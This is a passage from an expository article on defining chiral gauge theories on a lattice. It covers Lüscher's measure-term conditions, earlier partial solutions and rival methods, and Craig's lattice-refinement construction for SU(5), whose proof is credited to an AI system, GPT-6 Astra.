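For nonabelian groups such as SU(5), where the order of two rotations matters, Lüscher argues from the continuum limit instead. In that limit, a local and covariant current would have to become a polynomial in the field and its derivatives, and no such polynomial has the required divergence if the anomaly does not cancel.

The force field has components that correspond only to the choice of axes, and in a consistent theory they have no effect on anything measurable. Lüscher explains that if an anomaly makes the divergence equation fail, these components are expected to couple to the fermions. The theory then loses unitarity, meaning that the probabilities of the physical outcomes no longer add up to one, and it becomes unusable. Many earlier attempts to put chiral theories on a lattice failed because they did not keep gauge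 invariance exact.

Lüscher found that if the fermions are free of anomalies, a current of zero meets all these demands in the limit of very smooth fields, and no other sensible choice exists. The difficulty lies entirely with rougher fields, which make up most of the integral over the links.

### Carrying a subspace around a loop

The remaining condition, integrability, concerns closed loops in the space of gauge fields, along which the links change continuously and return to their initial values. The space of left-handed fields changes with them and also returns, but a basis carried along with it may come back rotated.

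A spin-1/2 particle has a space of allowed states with only one dimension that behaves in this way. Let n be a direction in ordinary space, at an angle θ from the north pole and at longitude β. The matrix

n·σ = [cos θ, e^(−iβ) sin θ; e^(iβ) sin θ, −cos θ],

with its two rows separated by a semicolon, has eigenvalues +1 and −1 for every n. It plays the part of H, and its gap never closes. An eigenvector for +1 is

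v(β) = (cos(θ/2), e^(iβ) sin(θ/2)).

With θ fixed at 60 degrees, the vector is v(β) = (√3/2, e^(iβ)/2), which returns to itself when β goes once around the circle. This return depends on the choice of phase, because multiplying v(β) by any phase that depends on β gives an equally good eigenvector. Comparing phases at different points of the circle requires a rule for carrying the vector from one point to another.

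Projector transport supplies this rule. As the vector moves, its rate of change must have no component inside the allowed space, so it turns only as much as the motion of the space forces it to. Here the inner product of v with its derivative with respect to β is i sin²(θ/2) = i/4. The transported vector has to compensate for this and is

w(β) = e^(−iβ/4) v(β).

After the full circle, β = 2π and w = e^(−iπ/2) v(0) = −i v(0). The vector returns with its phase changed by a quarter turn, although the rule forbids any rotation within the allowed space.

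This quarter turn is an example of a Berry phase and depends only on the geometry of the path. The circle encloses a cap of the unit sphere with solid angle 2π(1 − cos 60°) = π, and the phase is half of this, π/2. A circle of latitude closer to the pole encloses less area and produces a smaller phase.

For left-handed fermions the procedure is the same, with N basis vectors instead of one. Craig writes P_t for the chiral projector at stage t of the path and transports vectors with a unitary operator Q_t that obeys

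dQ_t/dt = [dP_t/dt, P_t] Q_t, Q₀ = 1.

The bracket is the commutator, [A, B] = AB − BA. After a closed loop γ, the transported basis differs from the original by a unitary N × N matrix, whose determinant is the return phase 𝒯[γ]. The antifermion basis is fixed, so it does not contribute to this phase.

### The integrability condition

The measure current also assigns a phase to each loop. Adding up the measure term along γ and exponentiating gives

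W[γ] = exp(i ∮ 𝔏).

Integrability requires W[γ] = 𝒯[γ] for every closed loop of admissible fields.

The spin example shows why the two phases have to agree. With v(β) as the basis vector and no extra phase, the measure term per unit of β is i · (i/4) = −1/4. This adds up to −π/2 over the full circle, so W = −i, which equals the return phase. An extra phase φ(β) does not change W if e^(iφ) returns to its initial value after a full turn, so all consistent measures have the same W. A current that was zero everywhere on the circle would give W = 1, so no measure could have this current.

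Lüscher uses the condition to reconstruct the measure. In each connected region of admissible fields, one picks a starting configuration U₀ and any measure there. To define the measure at another configuration U, one follows a path of admissible fields from U₀ to U, carries the basis along by projector transport, and multiplies the measure by W⁻¹ for that path. Two paths from U₀ to U form a closed loop, around which the total phase is 𝒯 W⁻¹. If this phase is one for every loop, all paths give the same measure at U, and only the constant phase chosen at U₀ remains free.

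If the condition fails for even one loop, the measure at U depends on the route taken to U. The fermion integral then has several values for the same links, and the path integral over all links is not well defined.

### Small loops and loops that cannot shrink

Checking every loop directly looks hopeless, because each check involves the determinant of a complicated operator. For very small loops the condition becomes much simpler. Two independent changes of the links, η and ζ, span a tiny parallelogram in the space of gauge fields, and the phase around its edge is proportional to its area. The phase per unit area is the curvature. Equating the curvature of the current with that of the chiral projector gives

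δ_η 𝔏_ζ − δ_ζ 𝔏_η + 𝔏_[η,ζ] = i Tr{P̂₋ [δ_η P̂₋, δ_ζ P̂₋]}.

The left side contains only the measure term, and the right side contains only the projector. The third term on the left is needed because the result of two changes to nonabelian links depends on their order. In the spin example, the right side equals −1/2 per unit of solid angle. Multiplying by the cap's area, π, again gives −π/2.

If the curvatures match, then W = 𝒯 for any loop that can shrink to a point within the admissible fields. As the loop shrinks, it sweeps out a surface, and the curvatures on this surface determine how the phases W and 𝒯 change. Because the curvatures match, the ratio W/𝒯 stays constant. Both phases are one when the loop reaches a point, so the ratio must have been one from the start.

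For a loop that cannot shrink to a point, the ratio is still constant under small deformations, but it need not equal one. For example, suppose we change the spin example so that the allowed directions n form only a band around the sphere, which contains the circle at 60 degrees but neither pole. Adding a constant c to the measure term per unit of β leaves the curvature unchanged but multiplies W by e^(2πic). With c = 1/2, W becomes +i instead of −i, and the measure returns with the wrong sign after one turn. If the band included the north pole, the curvature condition would exclude this error, because longitude is undefined at the pole and the added term could not be smooth there.

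The space of admissible gauge fields does contain loops of this kind, for example in a theory with a single charge. Multiplying all the links that cross one boundary of the periodic lattice by e^(iα), and increasing α from 0 to 2π, produces a simple one. Each plaquette at the boundary contains two of these links with opposite orientation, so no plaquette changes and every field along the loop is admissible. But the product of links along a line around the lattice winds once around the unit circle, and no continuous deformation can undo this winding.

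The task would be easier if the space of fields had no such loops or separate regions, especially if gauge invariance were not required. *Four-dimensional lattice chiral gauge theories with anomalous fermion content* (2007) treats such a case, where the conditions reduce to locality and the curvature equation, and gives a measure term that satisfies both.

Loops that cannot shrink can make a theory inconsistent even when its ordinary anomaly cancels. An SU(2) theory with a single left-handed doublet has no anomaly in perturbation theory, but Witten discovered a global anomaly that makes it inconsistent. Lüscher suspected that on the lattice such anomalies appear as failures of the loop condition. *CP symmetry and lattice chiral gauge theories* agrees, and with an odd number of such doublets, no current meets all the requirements. One Standard Model generation has four doublets under the weak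 force, three of quarks and one of leptons, so it avoids this particular problem.

The whole sphere of directions n gives a different obstruction. The total curvature of any smooth current over a closed surface is zero, but the projector curvature totals −1/2 · 4π = −2π over the sphere. No smooth current can therefore match it everywhere, so even the curvature equation has no solution. Lüscher recalls that the ordinary gauge anomaly in continuous spacetime has a similar origin, involving two-dimensional spheres that cannot shrink to a point in the space of gauge fields when fields that differ only by a gauge transformation count as the same.

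### What Theorem 4.1 states

Lüscher had reduced the construction of a chiral gauge theory to a search for a current, and solved it completely only for abelian groups. Craig's Theorem 4.1 asserts that a suitable current exists for SU(5) with left-handed fermions in the 10 + 5-bar. If the admissibility bound ε is small enough, there is a current, defined for all admissible fields, with these properties:

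- It is smooth and gauge-covariant.
- Its dependence on distant links falls off exponentially, and so do its derivatives of every order.
- Its divergence equals the lattice gauge anomaly at every point.
- Its phase W equals the return phase 𝒯 for every closed loop of admissible fields, including loops that cannot shrink to a point.

The same ε and λ hold for every lattice size and every region of admissible fields. The current then determines the fermion measure in each region up to a constant phase.

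The theorem also states that the current transforms as an axial vector under the lattice's rotations and reflections, as Lüscher had asked. An axial vector keeps its sign when all coordinates are reversed. A further rule relates the current to that of the theory with all charges reversed.

These rules apply to the current, so they leave the constant phases open, and some choices may break a discrete symmetry such as reflection. Craig expects symmetry and cluster decomposition, the principle that distant experiments give independent results, to restrict the phases. Such requirements lead to familiar parameters such as the θ angle, which in continuous spacetime sets the relative phase of contributions with different numbers of instantons.

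## Earlier solutions and where they stopped

In 1998 Lüscher found a measure current that meets all these conditions for the group U(1), which describes electromagnetism and hypercharge. A fermion of integer charge e couples to the link variable raised to the power e. Because U(1) link variables commute, the flux through a plaquette depends linearly on the link angles, and both main steps of the construction rely on this linearity.

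### The possible forms of the abelian anomaly

In Lüscher's abelian theory a field is admissible if the flux F_μν(x) through every plaquette, measured as an angle, is smaller than some ε < π/3. The net flux out of a lattice cube is always a multiple of 2π. With less than π/3 through each of the six faces, the total is less than 2π and must be zero, so an admissible field contains no magnetic monopoles. On an infinite lattice it therefore has a potential A_μ(x), with U(x, μ) = e^(iA_μ(x)), whose differences between neighboring points give the flux exactly:

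F_μν(x) = [A_ν(x + μ) − A_ν(x)] − [A_μ(x + ν) − A_μ(x)].

With the help of this potential, Lüscher, in *Topology and the axial anomaly in abelian lattice gauge theories*, worked out every form that the lattice anomaly can take. The anomaly is local and gauge-invariant, and its sum over all points doesn't respond to a change of the links in a finite region. Any quantity q(x) with these properties has the form

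q(x) = α + β_μν F_μν(x) + γ ε_μνρσ F_μν(x) F_ρσ(x + μ + ν) + (∇*·k)(x),

summed over repeated directions. Here α, β_μν and γ are constants, and k is a local, gauge-invariant current. The symbol ε_μνρσ is +1 or −1 for even and odd orderings of the four directions, and 0 if a direction repeats. The symmetries of the lattice rule out the first two terms for the anomaly.

The proof multiplies the potential A by a number t that runs from 0 to 1. Adding up the changes in q(x) as t increases shows that q(x) is a constant plus a sum over the links, in which the A on each link is multiplied by a coefficient. Gauge invariance makes these coefficients a divergence-free current, and on a lattice such a current is itself the divergence of an antisymmetric tensor. Rearranging the sum then turns A into F, and similar steps extract the second factor of F. Fujiwara, Suzuki and Wu, in *Non-commutative Differential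 Calculus and the Axial Anomaly in Abelian Lattice Gauge Theories*, later gave an algebraic proof for any number of dimensions.

Only the γ term is an obstacle, because the divergence of the measure current cannot cancel it. Its coefficient is proportional to the sum of e³ over all fermions, which is zero for the hypercharges of one generation. When this sum vanishes, the whole anomaly is the divergence of a local current at any lattice spacing, not only in the limit of smooth fields.

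### Shrinking the potential to zero

A current with the right divergence may still give the wrong phases around loops. To get these right, Lüscher shrinks the potential again, along the path

U_t(x, μ) = e^(itA_μ(x)), 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.

The path starts with every link equal to one and ends at the given field. Its flux is tF, which never exceeds F, so every field on the way is admissible. A small change η of the final field gives a neighboring path from the same starting point, and the two paths enclose a narrow strip in the space of fields. Lüscher's candidate for the measure term is the projector curvature added up over this strip:

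i ∫₀¹ dt Tr{P̂₋ [∂_t P̂₋, δ_η P̂₋]}.

In the spin example of the previous section, the paths would be meridians from the north pole to the circle at 60 degrees. Two meridians separated by a small longitude dβ enclose a solid angle of (1 − cos 60°) dβ = dβ/2. The projector curvature is −1/2 per unit of solid angle, so the strip between them contributes −1/4 per unit of β, the same value as the direct calculation with the basis v(β).

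The strip integral has the correct curvature but depends on the choice of gauge for A. Lüscher repairs this with the additional term

∫₀¹ dt δ_η Σ A_μ(x) k̄_μ(x),

where k̄ is the current from the anomaly theorem, averaged over the lattice symmetries and evaluated at the potential tA. The term is the change of a single function, so its own curvature is zero and the phases around small loops stay as they were. It cancels the gauge dependence of the strip integral, and the divergence of the total current then equals the anomaly.

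### The periodic lattice

On a periodic lattice the potential need not be periodic, and the total flux through each plane is 2π times an integer. No continuous path of admissible fields can change these integers. The largest hypercharge is 6, so the bound of 1/30 that guarantees the gap for the fermions becomes ε < 1/180 for the links. A plane then needs at least 34 points on each side to hold one unit of flux.

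For each set of fluxes, the space of admissible fields is a high-dimensional torus times a convex region. On a lattice with ten points in each direction, the torus has 10,003 dimensions. Of these, 9,999 correspond to turning the axes at a single point through a full circle, and four to the winding loops around the lattice described in the previous section. Every loop in the space that cannot be shrunk to a point is a combination of these, so Lüscher had only two kinds of loop to check.

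For a loop that turns the axes at one point y, the divergence equation fixes the phase, and both W and the return phase 𝒯 equal e^(2πi𝒜(y)). For a winding loop, reversing all four coordinates maps the loop onto itself in the opposite direction, up to a gauge transformation, so W and 𝒯 agree up to a sign. Each fermion of odd charge can contribute a factor of −1 to this sign. Without flux, these factors are the same for all odd charges, and they cancel because the cubes of the charges can sum to zero only if the number of odd charges is even.

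With flux, Lüscher's proof needs an even number of fermions for each odd value of |e|. A theory with charges 3, 4, 5 and −6 fails this condition because 3 and 5 each occur only once. His theorem therefore covers it only without flux, even though the cubes of the charges add up to zero (27 + 64 + 125 − 216). Lüscher could not tell whether the condition was fundamental or only technical. The hypercharges of one generation satisfy this condition, with six fields of |y| = 1 and two of |y| = 3.

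The infinite-lattice current also needs a correction on a finite lattice, because influences can travel around the periodic directions. The correction shrinks exponentially as the lattice grows, and the proof holds once the lattice is large enough compared with the range of the overlap operator. Lüscher considered the result mainly of theoretical interest, since it settles a question of principle but is too complicated for simulations.

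### Why shrinking fails for color

In a nonabelian theory the field strength contains products of potentials as well as derivatives. In continuum notation it is F = dA + A∧A, where dA stands for the derivatives and A∧A for the commutators of the components of A. Suppose that F = 0, so no physical field is present and dA = −A∧A. The shrunken potential tA has the field strength

t dA + t² A∧A = (t² − t) A∧A.

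This vanishes at t = 0 and t = 1, but at t = 1/2 it equals −(1/4) A∧A. A can be arbitrarily large even when F = 0, because a rapidly varying choice of axes produces a large potential. The intermediate fields can therefore exceed any fixed bound.

Three rotations are enough to show this on a single plaquette. The Pauli matrices σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ generate rotations about three perpendicular axes in SU(2), which is a subgroup of SU(5). Let the four factors of the plaquette be iσ₁, iσ₂, iσ₃ and 1. Their product is the identity, so the plaquette carries no field. Halving the potential replaces each half turn by a quarter turn, and the product becomes

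e^(iπσ₁/4) e^(iπσ₂/4) e^(iπσ₃/4) = e^(iπσ₂/4).

Three half turns about perpendicular axes cancel, but three quarter turns combine into a single quarter turn. The new plaquette is 2 sin(π/8) ≈ 0.77 from the identity, while the argument for the gap in the SU(5) theory requires a distance of less than 1/60. Outside that bound the projector may jump discontinuously, and the strip integral is then no longer well defined.

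The classification of the anomaly relies on the same shrinking, so it does not carry over either. In Lüscher's nonabelian framework, finding a current with the right divergence and curvature becomes a classification problem in six dimensions, four from the lattice and two continuous ones that describe changes of the links. Lüscher solved this problem to every order in the lattice spacing, but not at a fixed spacing. *More about the axial anomaly on the lattice* conjectured, but did not prove, that the related axial anomaly follows the abelian pattern for nonabelian groups. Even a full classification would not have dealt with the loops that cannot shrink, because nobody had a simple description, like the torus above, of the space of admissible nonabelian fields.

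### Partial results for nonabelian groups

Perturbation theory avoids the difficulty. Lüscher's *Lattice regularization of chiral gauge theories to all orders of perturbation theory* expands the measure term in powers of the coupling, for any compact group and any anomaly-free set of fermions. At the lowest order, a gauge transformation only adds a derivative to the gauge field A, so the color components behave like independent abelian fields and the abelian theorem applies to them. Lüscher then subtracts a gauge-invariant expression that reproduces this order, which leaves a problem of the same kind one order higher, and repeats the step at every order.

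Because the anomalies cancel, the measure term starts at the fourth power of the coupling. The interactions it adds also shrink with the lattice spacing, so Lüscher thought it unlikely that calculations of weak processes would ever need to include them explicitly. The construction consistently regularizes every term of the expansion in the coupling, but it does not provide a measure for fields far from the trivial one or cover global anomalies.

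Suzuki, in *Real Representation in Chiral Gauge Theories on the Lattice*, obtained a measure for all admissible fields, but only for fermions whose color matrices can be made real. For these fermions, every left-handed basis vector v has a left-handed partner B⁻¹v* orthogonal to it, where B is a fixed matrix and the star denotes complex conjugation. Two bases made of such pairs differ by a symplectic matrix, whose determinant is always one, so they define the same measure. The measure term is therefore zero, and the measure returns to itself around every loop of fields. Suzuki's method works for the gluino, the partner of the gluon in supersymmetric theories. It does not work for the 10 + 5-bar, where the partner of v would carry the opposite charges and so belong to a different theory. Real fermions also have no gauge anomaly on the lattice, so the hardest part of the problem does not arise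 for them.

*A construction of the Glashow-Weinberg-Salam model on the lattice* (2007), by Kadoh and Kikukawa, came closest to the Standard Model. It constructed a measure for the electroweak theory, which has the group SU(2) × U(1). SU(2) is easier than SU(5) because a doublet is equivalent to its complex conjugate. The projector curvature therefore vanishes when hypercharge is switched off, and only a sign is left undetermined for each doublet. The four doublets of a generation can share one basis, so their signs cancel. As Craig notes, the measure exists on sufficiently large lattices and only for fields without hypercharge flux. It also doesn't include the strong force as a gauge field.

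Kikukawa later proposed a gauge-invariant measure for Spin(10), a larger group that contains SU(5). Spin(10)'s sixteen-component multiplet consists of the 10 + 5-bar and a right-handed neutrino, so the proposal had the right fermions for the full Standard Model. Kikukawa did not prove that the measure is smooth and local for general admissible fields. Without that proof, the measure may have the same defects that ruled out an always-positive fermion integral.

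### Making the unwanted partners heavy

Most rival approaches leave the right-handed partners, also called mirror fermions, on the lattice and try to remove their effects. In 1986 Estia Eichten and John Preskill proposed adding a strong interaction that respects the gauge symmetry and acts among several fermions at nearby points. The interaction was meant to bind the unwanted particles into heavy states while leaving the wanted ones massless. Maarten Golterman, Donald Petcher and Elena Rivas studied the model in 1993 and found no phase in which this happens. The massless particles either came with their partners or disappeared along with them.

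Symmetric mass generation is a newer version of this idea. Its supporters argue that interactions can make a set of mirror fermions massive without breaking the gauge symmetry, if the set's anomalies cancel. When they do this, a mirror fermion's propagator, the average of ψψ̄, often becomes zero at zero momentum, where a massless particle would make it infinite. Golterman and Yigal Shamir found in *Propagator zeros and lattice chiral gauge theories* (2023) that when the force field is present, such a zero acts like a ghost, a state with negative probability, so the theory loses unitarity.

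In 2025 the two physicists revised their argument. They now held that some zeros only reflect a poor choice of field and are harmless. But the Nielsen-Ninomiya theorem then applies to the remaining massless particles, which must come in left- and right-handed pairs unless one of the theorem's assumptions fails. This objection doesn't rule out models that violate an assumption, but their supporters have to say which one.

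### Walls and boundaries in five dimensions

Kaplan's domain walls separate left-handed and right-handed particles along a fifth dimension. A fermion in five dimensions, with a mass that changes sign across a four-dimensional wall, has a massless left-handed state bound to the wall. If the fifth dimension is finite, a second wall has a right-handed state. This suits the strong force, and lattice physicists use such fermions routinely. In a chiral theory, the force field must act on one wall but not the other, so it has to change somewhere in between.

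Lüscher's framework has a similar structure. If the fifth coordinate is treated as t, a path of link configurations is a force field in five dimensions, and the phase W removes the dependence on the field between the walls. Preliminary studies suggested to Lüscher that the two descriptions agree in a suitable limit. Domain walls alone do not supply W, so the phase problem remains in five dimensions.

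In 2015 Dorota Grabowska and Kaplan proposed smoothing the force field along the fifth dimension so that almost none of it would reach the far wall. But smoothing doesn't change the number of instantons, which still affects the mirror fermions.

In 2023, Kaplan removed the second wall by using a five-dimensional solid with a single boundary, like the surface of a ball. In *Weyl Fermions on a Finite Lattice* (2023), Kaplan and Srimoyee Sen showed that an unpaired left-handed fermion appears on such a boundary even in very simple lattice models without forces. With forces, the theory contains nonlocal interactions proportional to the gauge anomaly. The proposal therefore cannot produce a local theory unless the anomaly cancels. Kaplan and Sen regarded this result as an important check.

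Golterman and Shamir replied in 2024 that five-dimensional proposals of this kind keep too many conservation laws. The five-dimensional theory conserves fermion number exactly, but a chiral gauge theory should not when the index of D is nonzero. *A lattice formulation of Weyl fermions on a single curved surface* (2024) gives a concrete example of the problem on a three-dimensional lattice with a spherical wall. Without a force field, the wall carried a single left- or right-handed fermion. When magnetic flux passed through the sphere, a second massless state of opposite handedness appeared at the center, where the field is singular, so the theory was no longer chiral. These objections concern fields with nontrivial topology and don't cast doubt on the unpaired fermion in the simpler case.

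*Unpaired Weyl fermion on an axion string in a finite lattice* (2025) continued the research on single defects, using a string instead of a wall. *Lattice Hamiltonians for Chiral Gauge Theories* (November 2026), which appeared after Craig's preprint, took up the Hamiltonian formulation, which puts space on a lattice but keeps time continuous.

### Restoring gauge invariance in a limit

Other methods break gauge invariance on the lattice. The Rome approach keeps Wilson's cosine term, fixes a particular gauge, and adds correction terms to the action. Physicists must tune the coefficients of these terms until gauge invariance returns in the continuum limit. This works in perturbation theory, but a definition of the Standard Model would need a proof that the tuning also works outside it.

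A method from the 1990s that comes closer to Craig's puts the fermions on a much finer lattice than the force field and fills in the missing links by interpolation. The fermions then move in a smooth field, and the violation of gauge invariance becomes small, but it vanishes only when the fermion lattice becomes infinitely fine. Witten counts several proposals of roughly this type among the forerunners of the 2026 constructions. Craig also fills in links on finer lattices, but uses them only to find the phase of the measure. The fermions stay on the original lattice, where the overlap operator keeps the action exactly gauge-invariant.

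## Comparing the same gauge field on finer and finer lattices

Lüscher's abelian construction finds the measure term by following a gauge field while its potential shrinks to zero. Craig instead keeps the field fixed and refines the lattice. The spacing falls from 1 to 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, and comparing each lattice with the next finer one gives one part of the measure term. On a very fine lattice, every plaquette of the field is close to the identity, which is also why Lüscher shrinks the potential. Craig proposed this strategy, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof for SU(5) with the 10 + 5-bar.

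The finer lattices serve only to calculate how the phase of the measure should change with the original links U. The physical theory stays on the original lattice.

### A smooth field from the links

The links specify how to carry a color vector along the edges of the original lattice, but a finer lattice also has edges between those. Craig therefore first builds a connection, a rule for carrying color vectors along any path in continuous spacetime.

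Every point y of continuous spacetime needs its own five-dimensional color space, built from the color spaces at nearby lattice points. Each lattice point i receives a weight ρ_i(y) that varies smoothly with y and vanishes beyond a fixed distance. If the construction used only the nearest lattice point, the color space would change abruptly midway between two lattice points. The weights at any y add up to one, and at most four lattice points in each direction, or 4⁴ = 256 in all, have nonzero weight there.

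The next step is to define a matrix u_ij that carries color from a lattice point j to a nearby point i. Multiplying the links along a path gives such a matrix, but different paths give slightly different results. Craig uses paths that finish all their steps in one direction before starting the next, which leaves 4! = 24 orders of the directions. Swapping two neighboring directions in the order moves the path across at most nine plaquettes, and at most six swaps turn any order into any other. The matrices for two orders therefore differ by at most 6 · 9 · ε = 54ε, where ε is the admissibility bound on the plaquettes. The average of the 24 matrices is nearly in SU(5), and a small correction puts it exactly in SU(5).

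These matrices are still slightly inconsistent, because carrying color from j to i through a third point k can differ from the direct route by an amount of order ε. To remove the inconsistency, Craig considers lists of color vectors, one vector for each lattice point near y, and a matrix K that acts on them with the blocks

K_ij = √ρ_i u_ij √ρ_j.

If the routes agreed exactly, K would leave unchanged every list obtained by carrying a single color vector to all the points and multiplying by √ρ_i, and it would send every list orthogonal to these to zero. With 256 points, K has 1,280 eigenvalues, so five would equal 1 and the other 1,275 would equal 0. For a small enough ε, the inconsistency moves the eigenvalues by less than 1/8. The eigenvectors of the five eigenvalues near 1 span the color space at y. The gap between the two groups of eigenvalues lets this space vary smoothly with y and with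 the links, just as the gap of H does for the chiral projector.

Projector transport, the rule that also carries the fermion basis, then moves color vectors from point to point. A last correction removes an overall phase, which puts the result in SU(5). The field strength of this connection is at most a constant times ε everywhere. The connection at each point depends only on the links in a fixed neighborhood, and rotating the axes of the original lattice rotates the connection accordingly. Witten notes that filling in a lattice field this way always involves arbitrary choices, but that these choices can respect gauge invariance and all the lattice symmetries.

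### Sampling the field

At level n, the lattice spacing is 3⁻ⁿ times the original spacing. Craig obtains the links at this level by using the connection to carry color along the short edges. The connection is the same at every level.

The matrix for a short edge also depends on the color axes at its two ends. Each lattice point is the parent of the 81 points on the next finer lattice that lie within one fine step of it in each direction, including the point at the same position. Each child gets its axes from its parent, carried along the straight line between them. Dividing the spacing by three gives every fine point a unique nearest parent. Dividing by two would leave some points halfway between two parents, and a rule for choosing one of them would break the lattice's reflection symmetry.

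Suppose an original edge runs from 0 to 1, with new points at 1/3 and 2/3. The point at 1/3 takes its axes from 0 and the point at 2/3 takes its axes from 1, so the two outer links are the identity. The middle link is the matrix that carries color along the entire edge. Not every link therefore approaches the identity as the lattice is refined, and the proof doesn't require this.

This explains why refinement avoids the problem that stopped the shrinking method. In the example from the previous section, a plaquette made of the half turns iσ₁, iσ₂ and iσ₃ and the identity carried no field, but halving the potential produced a large one. Suppose the neighboring plaquettes carry no field either. Refinement divides the square into nine and puts each half turn on the middle link of its side, without splitting it into smaller rotations. The central small square contains the original four factors,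 whose product is the identity. Each of the four squares next to it contains one of these factors and its inverse, and the four corner squares contain only identity matrices, so none of the nine small squares carries any field.

If a field is present, its flux spreads over the small squares. In electromagnetism, a uniform flux of 0.009 through an original plaquette becomes 0.001 through each of the nine. For SU(5), every sampled plaquette U_h(p) on a lattice of spacing h obeys

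‖1 − U_h(p)‖ ≤ Cεh²,

with a fixed constant C. The factor h² is the area of the square.

The original links U are the first member of the sequence. Sampling the connection at spacing 1 would not quite give them back, because the averaging changes each link by up to a constant times ε. Starting with these slightly different links would produce a measure for the wrong overlap operator. The sequence is therefore U⁽⁰⁾ = U, followed by the sampled fields U⁽¹⁾, U⁽²⁾ and so on with spacings 1/3, 1/9 and smaller. For an original lattice with ten points in each direction, its first members are:

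| Level n | Spacing | Lattice points | Components of a fermion field | Bound on the plaquettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 600,000 | ε |
| 1 | 1/3 | 810,000 | 48.6 million | Cε/9 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 65.6 million | 3.94 billion | Cε/81 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 5.31 billion | 319 billion | Cε/729 |

The original links fully determine every sampled field, so refinement adds no new variables to the path integral. Witten describes the method as using the behavior near a continuum limit to define a measure for lattice fermions. This limit differs from the physical theory's continuum limit, which would take the spacing of the original lattice to zero, because refinement keeps both U and that physical spacing fixed.

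### Putting two lattices in one space

The Hermitian Wilson operator H(U⁽⁰⁾) acts on 600,000 components and H(U⁽¹⁾) on 48.6 million. Comparing their projectors requires a common space. Craig embeds the coarse fields in the fine space by copying the value at each parent to its 81 children:

(I_n ψ)(child) = ψ(parent)/9.

The factor 1/9 preserves the norm. Each copy has 1/81 of the parent's squared norm, and there are 81 copies.

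The children's color axes are the parent's axes carried along, so copying a color vector's numerical components carries the vector along too. The matrix I_n is therefore the same for every link configuration and adds no phase of its own when the links change. The sampled links contain all the dependence on U, including the part that comes from the moving axes.

The copied fields fill 600,000 of the 48.6 million dimensions. The remaining 48 million contain the fields whose values on each parent's 81 children add up to zero. The coarse operator doesn't act on these fields, so Craig has to choose how to extend it to them, and uses γ5.

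The formula D = 1 + γ5 sign H, with the lattice spacing set to one, shows the reason for this choice. If H is γ5 on the added states, then sign H is also γ5, and D = 1 + γ5² = 2, the value that the overlap operator gives to doublers. Extending H by −γ5 instead would give D = 0 and make all the added states massless.

The chiral projector selects half of the 48 million added states, those on which γ5 equals +1. The antifermion projector, P₊, selects the same states, so each added fermion state has an antifermion counterpart. Neither state depends on the links, and their factors in the measure cancel. The extended coarse operator therefore has the same return phase as the original coarse operator around every loop of gauge fields.

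The dimensions also match. When the index is zero, the left-handed space on the coarse lattice has 300,000 dimensions, and the added states bring the total to 24.3 million. This is half of the finer lattice's 48.6 million dimensions, as it should be.

### Interpolating the operators

Both operators now act on the same space, and a straight line connects them:

H_{n,s} = (1 − s) H(U⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾) + s [I_n H(U⁽ⁿ⁾) I_n† + γ5(1 − I_n I_n†)], 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

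I_n† is the adjoint of I_n, and I_n I_n† projects onto the copied fields. At s = 0 the expression is the fine operator, and at s = 1 it is the extended coarse operator.

The links U⁽ⁿ⁾ and U⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ stay fixed along this line, and only the operator H_{n,s} changes. For s between 0 and 1, H_{n,s} need not be the Wilson operator of any gauge field. The shrinking method failed for color because the gauge fields on its path could leave the admissible region. This line has no intermediate gauge fields, so that problem can't occur. The chiral projector needs only a gap, so it's enough to show that no eigenvalue of H_{n,s} reaches zero.

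The gap can close partway between the two operators even if both have gaps. In the spin example, n·σ and n′·σ both have eigenvalues +1 and −1, and the eigenvalues of (1 − s) n·σ + s n′·σ are plus and minus the length of the vector (1 − s)n + s n′. This length is at least cos 15° ≈ 0.97 if the two directions are 30 degrees apart, but it reaches zero at s = 1/2 if they are opposite.

Craig proves that, for small enough ε, there is one positive number g for which

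H_{n,s}² ≥ g²

at every level n, for every s, every admissible field and every lattice size. The proof first treats fermions without forces and then adds the gauge field.

### The gap without forces

When all links equal the identity, waves of different coarse momentum p don't mix. Copying a wave to the finer lattice produces a combination of the fine waves whose momentum k satisfies 3k = p up to multiples of 2π. There are three possible values of k in each direction, so 3⁴ = 81 in all. Each of these waves has four spin components, so the comparison at a given p is a 324 × 324 matrix, which is the same for each of the 15 color components.

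Along one direction, the copied wave contains the fine wave k with amplitude (1 + 2 cos k)/3. For p = 0, the amplitudes are 1 at k = 0 and 0 at k = ±2π/3, because copying a constant field gives a constant field.

At p = 0 the choice of embedding is crucial. The Hermitian Wilson operator of a constant field is −γ5 on both lattices, so H_{n,s} equals −γ5 on this field for every s. Had Craig used γ5 for the entire coarse endpoint, the interpolation on the constant field would have been

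(1 − s)(−γ5) + sγ5 = (2s − 1)γ5,

which vanishes at s = 1/2. The embedding puts the coarse operator exactly where it can prevent this. The other 80 fine momenta at p = 0 cause no trouble. There the fine operator has a positive coefficient of γ5, so adding γ5 cannot cancel it.

For general momenta, the fine operator has the form

H(k) = Σ Γ_μ sin k_μ + γ5 M(k), with Γ_μ = iγ5γ_μ and M(k) = Σ(1 − cos k_μ) − 1.

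The four matrices Γ_μ and γ5 square to one and anticommute with each other, so their coefficients behave like the components of a vector in five dimensions. Only the copied coarse field couples the 81 momenta, and it has four spin components. This reduces the equation for a zero eigenvalue from 324 components to four:

[1 + s (b·Γ)(c·Γ)] ζ = 0,

where ζ is the coarse part of the field, Γ stands for the five matrices, and b and c are real five-component vectors. A nonzero solution exists only if b and c point in exactly opposite directions.

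The first four components of c are sin p_μ. The corresponding components of b are weighted sums of sin k_μ over the fine momenta, and Craig shows that they have the same sign as sin p_μ whenever it is nonzero. For p_μ = 90°, the three fine values are 30°, −90° and 150°. Their squared amplitudes are about 0.829, 0.111 and 0.060, which add up to one, and their sines are 0.5, −1 and 0.5. The weighted sum is

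0.829 · 0.5 − 0.111 · 1 + 0.060 · 0.5 ≈ 0.33.

The exact expression for b divides each term by a positive quantity that is smallest at 30°, so the negative term stays smaller than the first. Two vectors cannot be opposite if the same component is nonzero and has the same sign in both, so there is no zero eigenvalue when at least one sin p_μ is nonzero. A similar comparison of the γ5 terms rules out a zero eigenvalue at the fifteen corners where all the sines vanish but p is not zero.

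The smallest absolute eigenvalue depends continuously on p and s. Since p ranges over a closed, bounded set and s over the interval from 0 to 1, it has a minimum g_*, which is positive because the eigenvalue is never zero. The argument doesn't give a numerical value for g_*, but g_* is at most 1 because the eigenvalues on the constant field are +1 and −1.

### The gap with a gauge field

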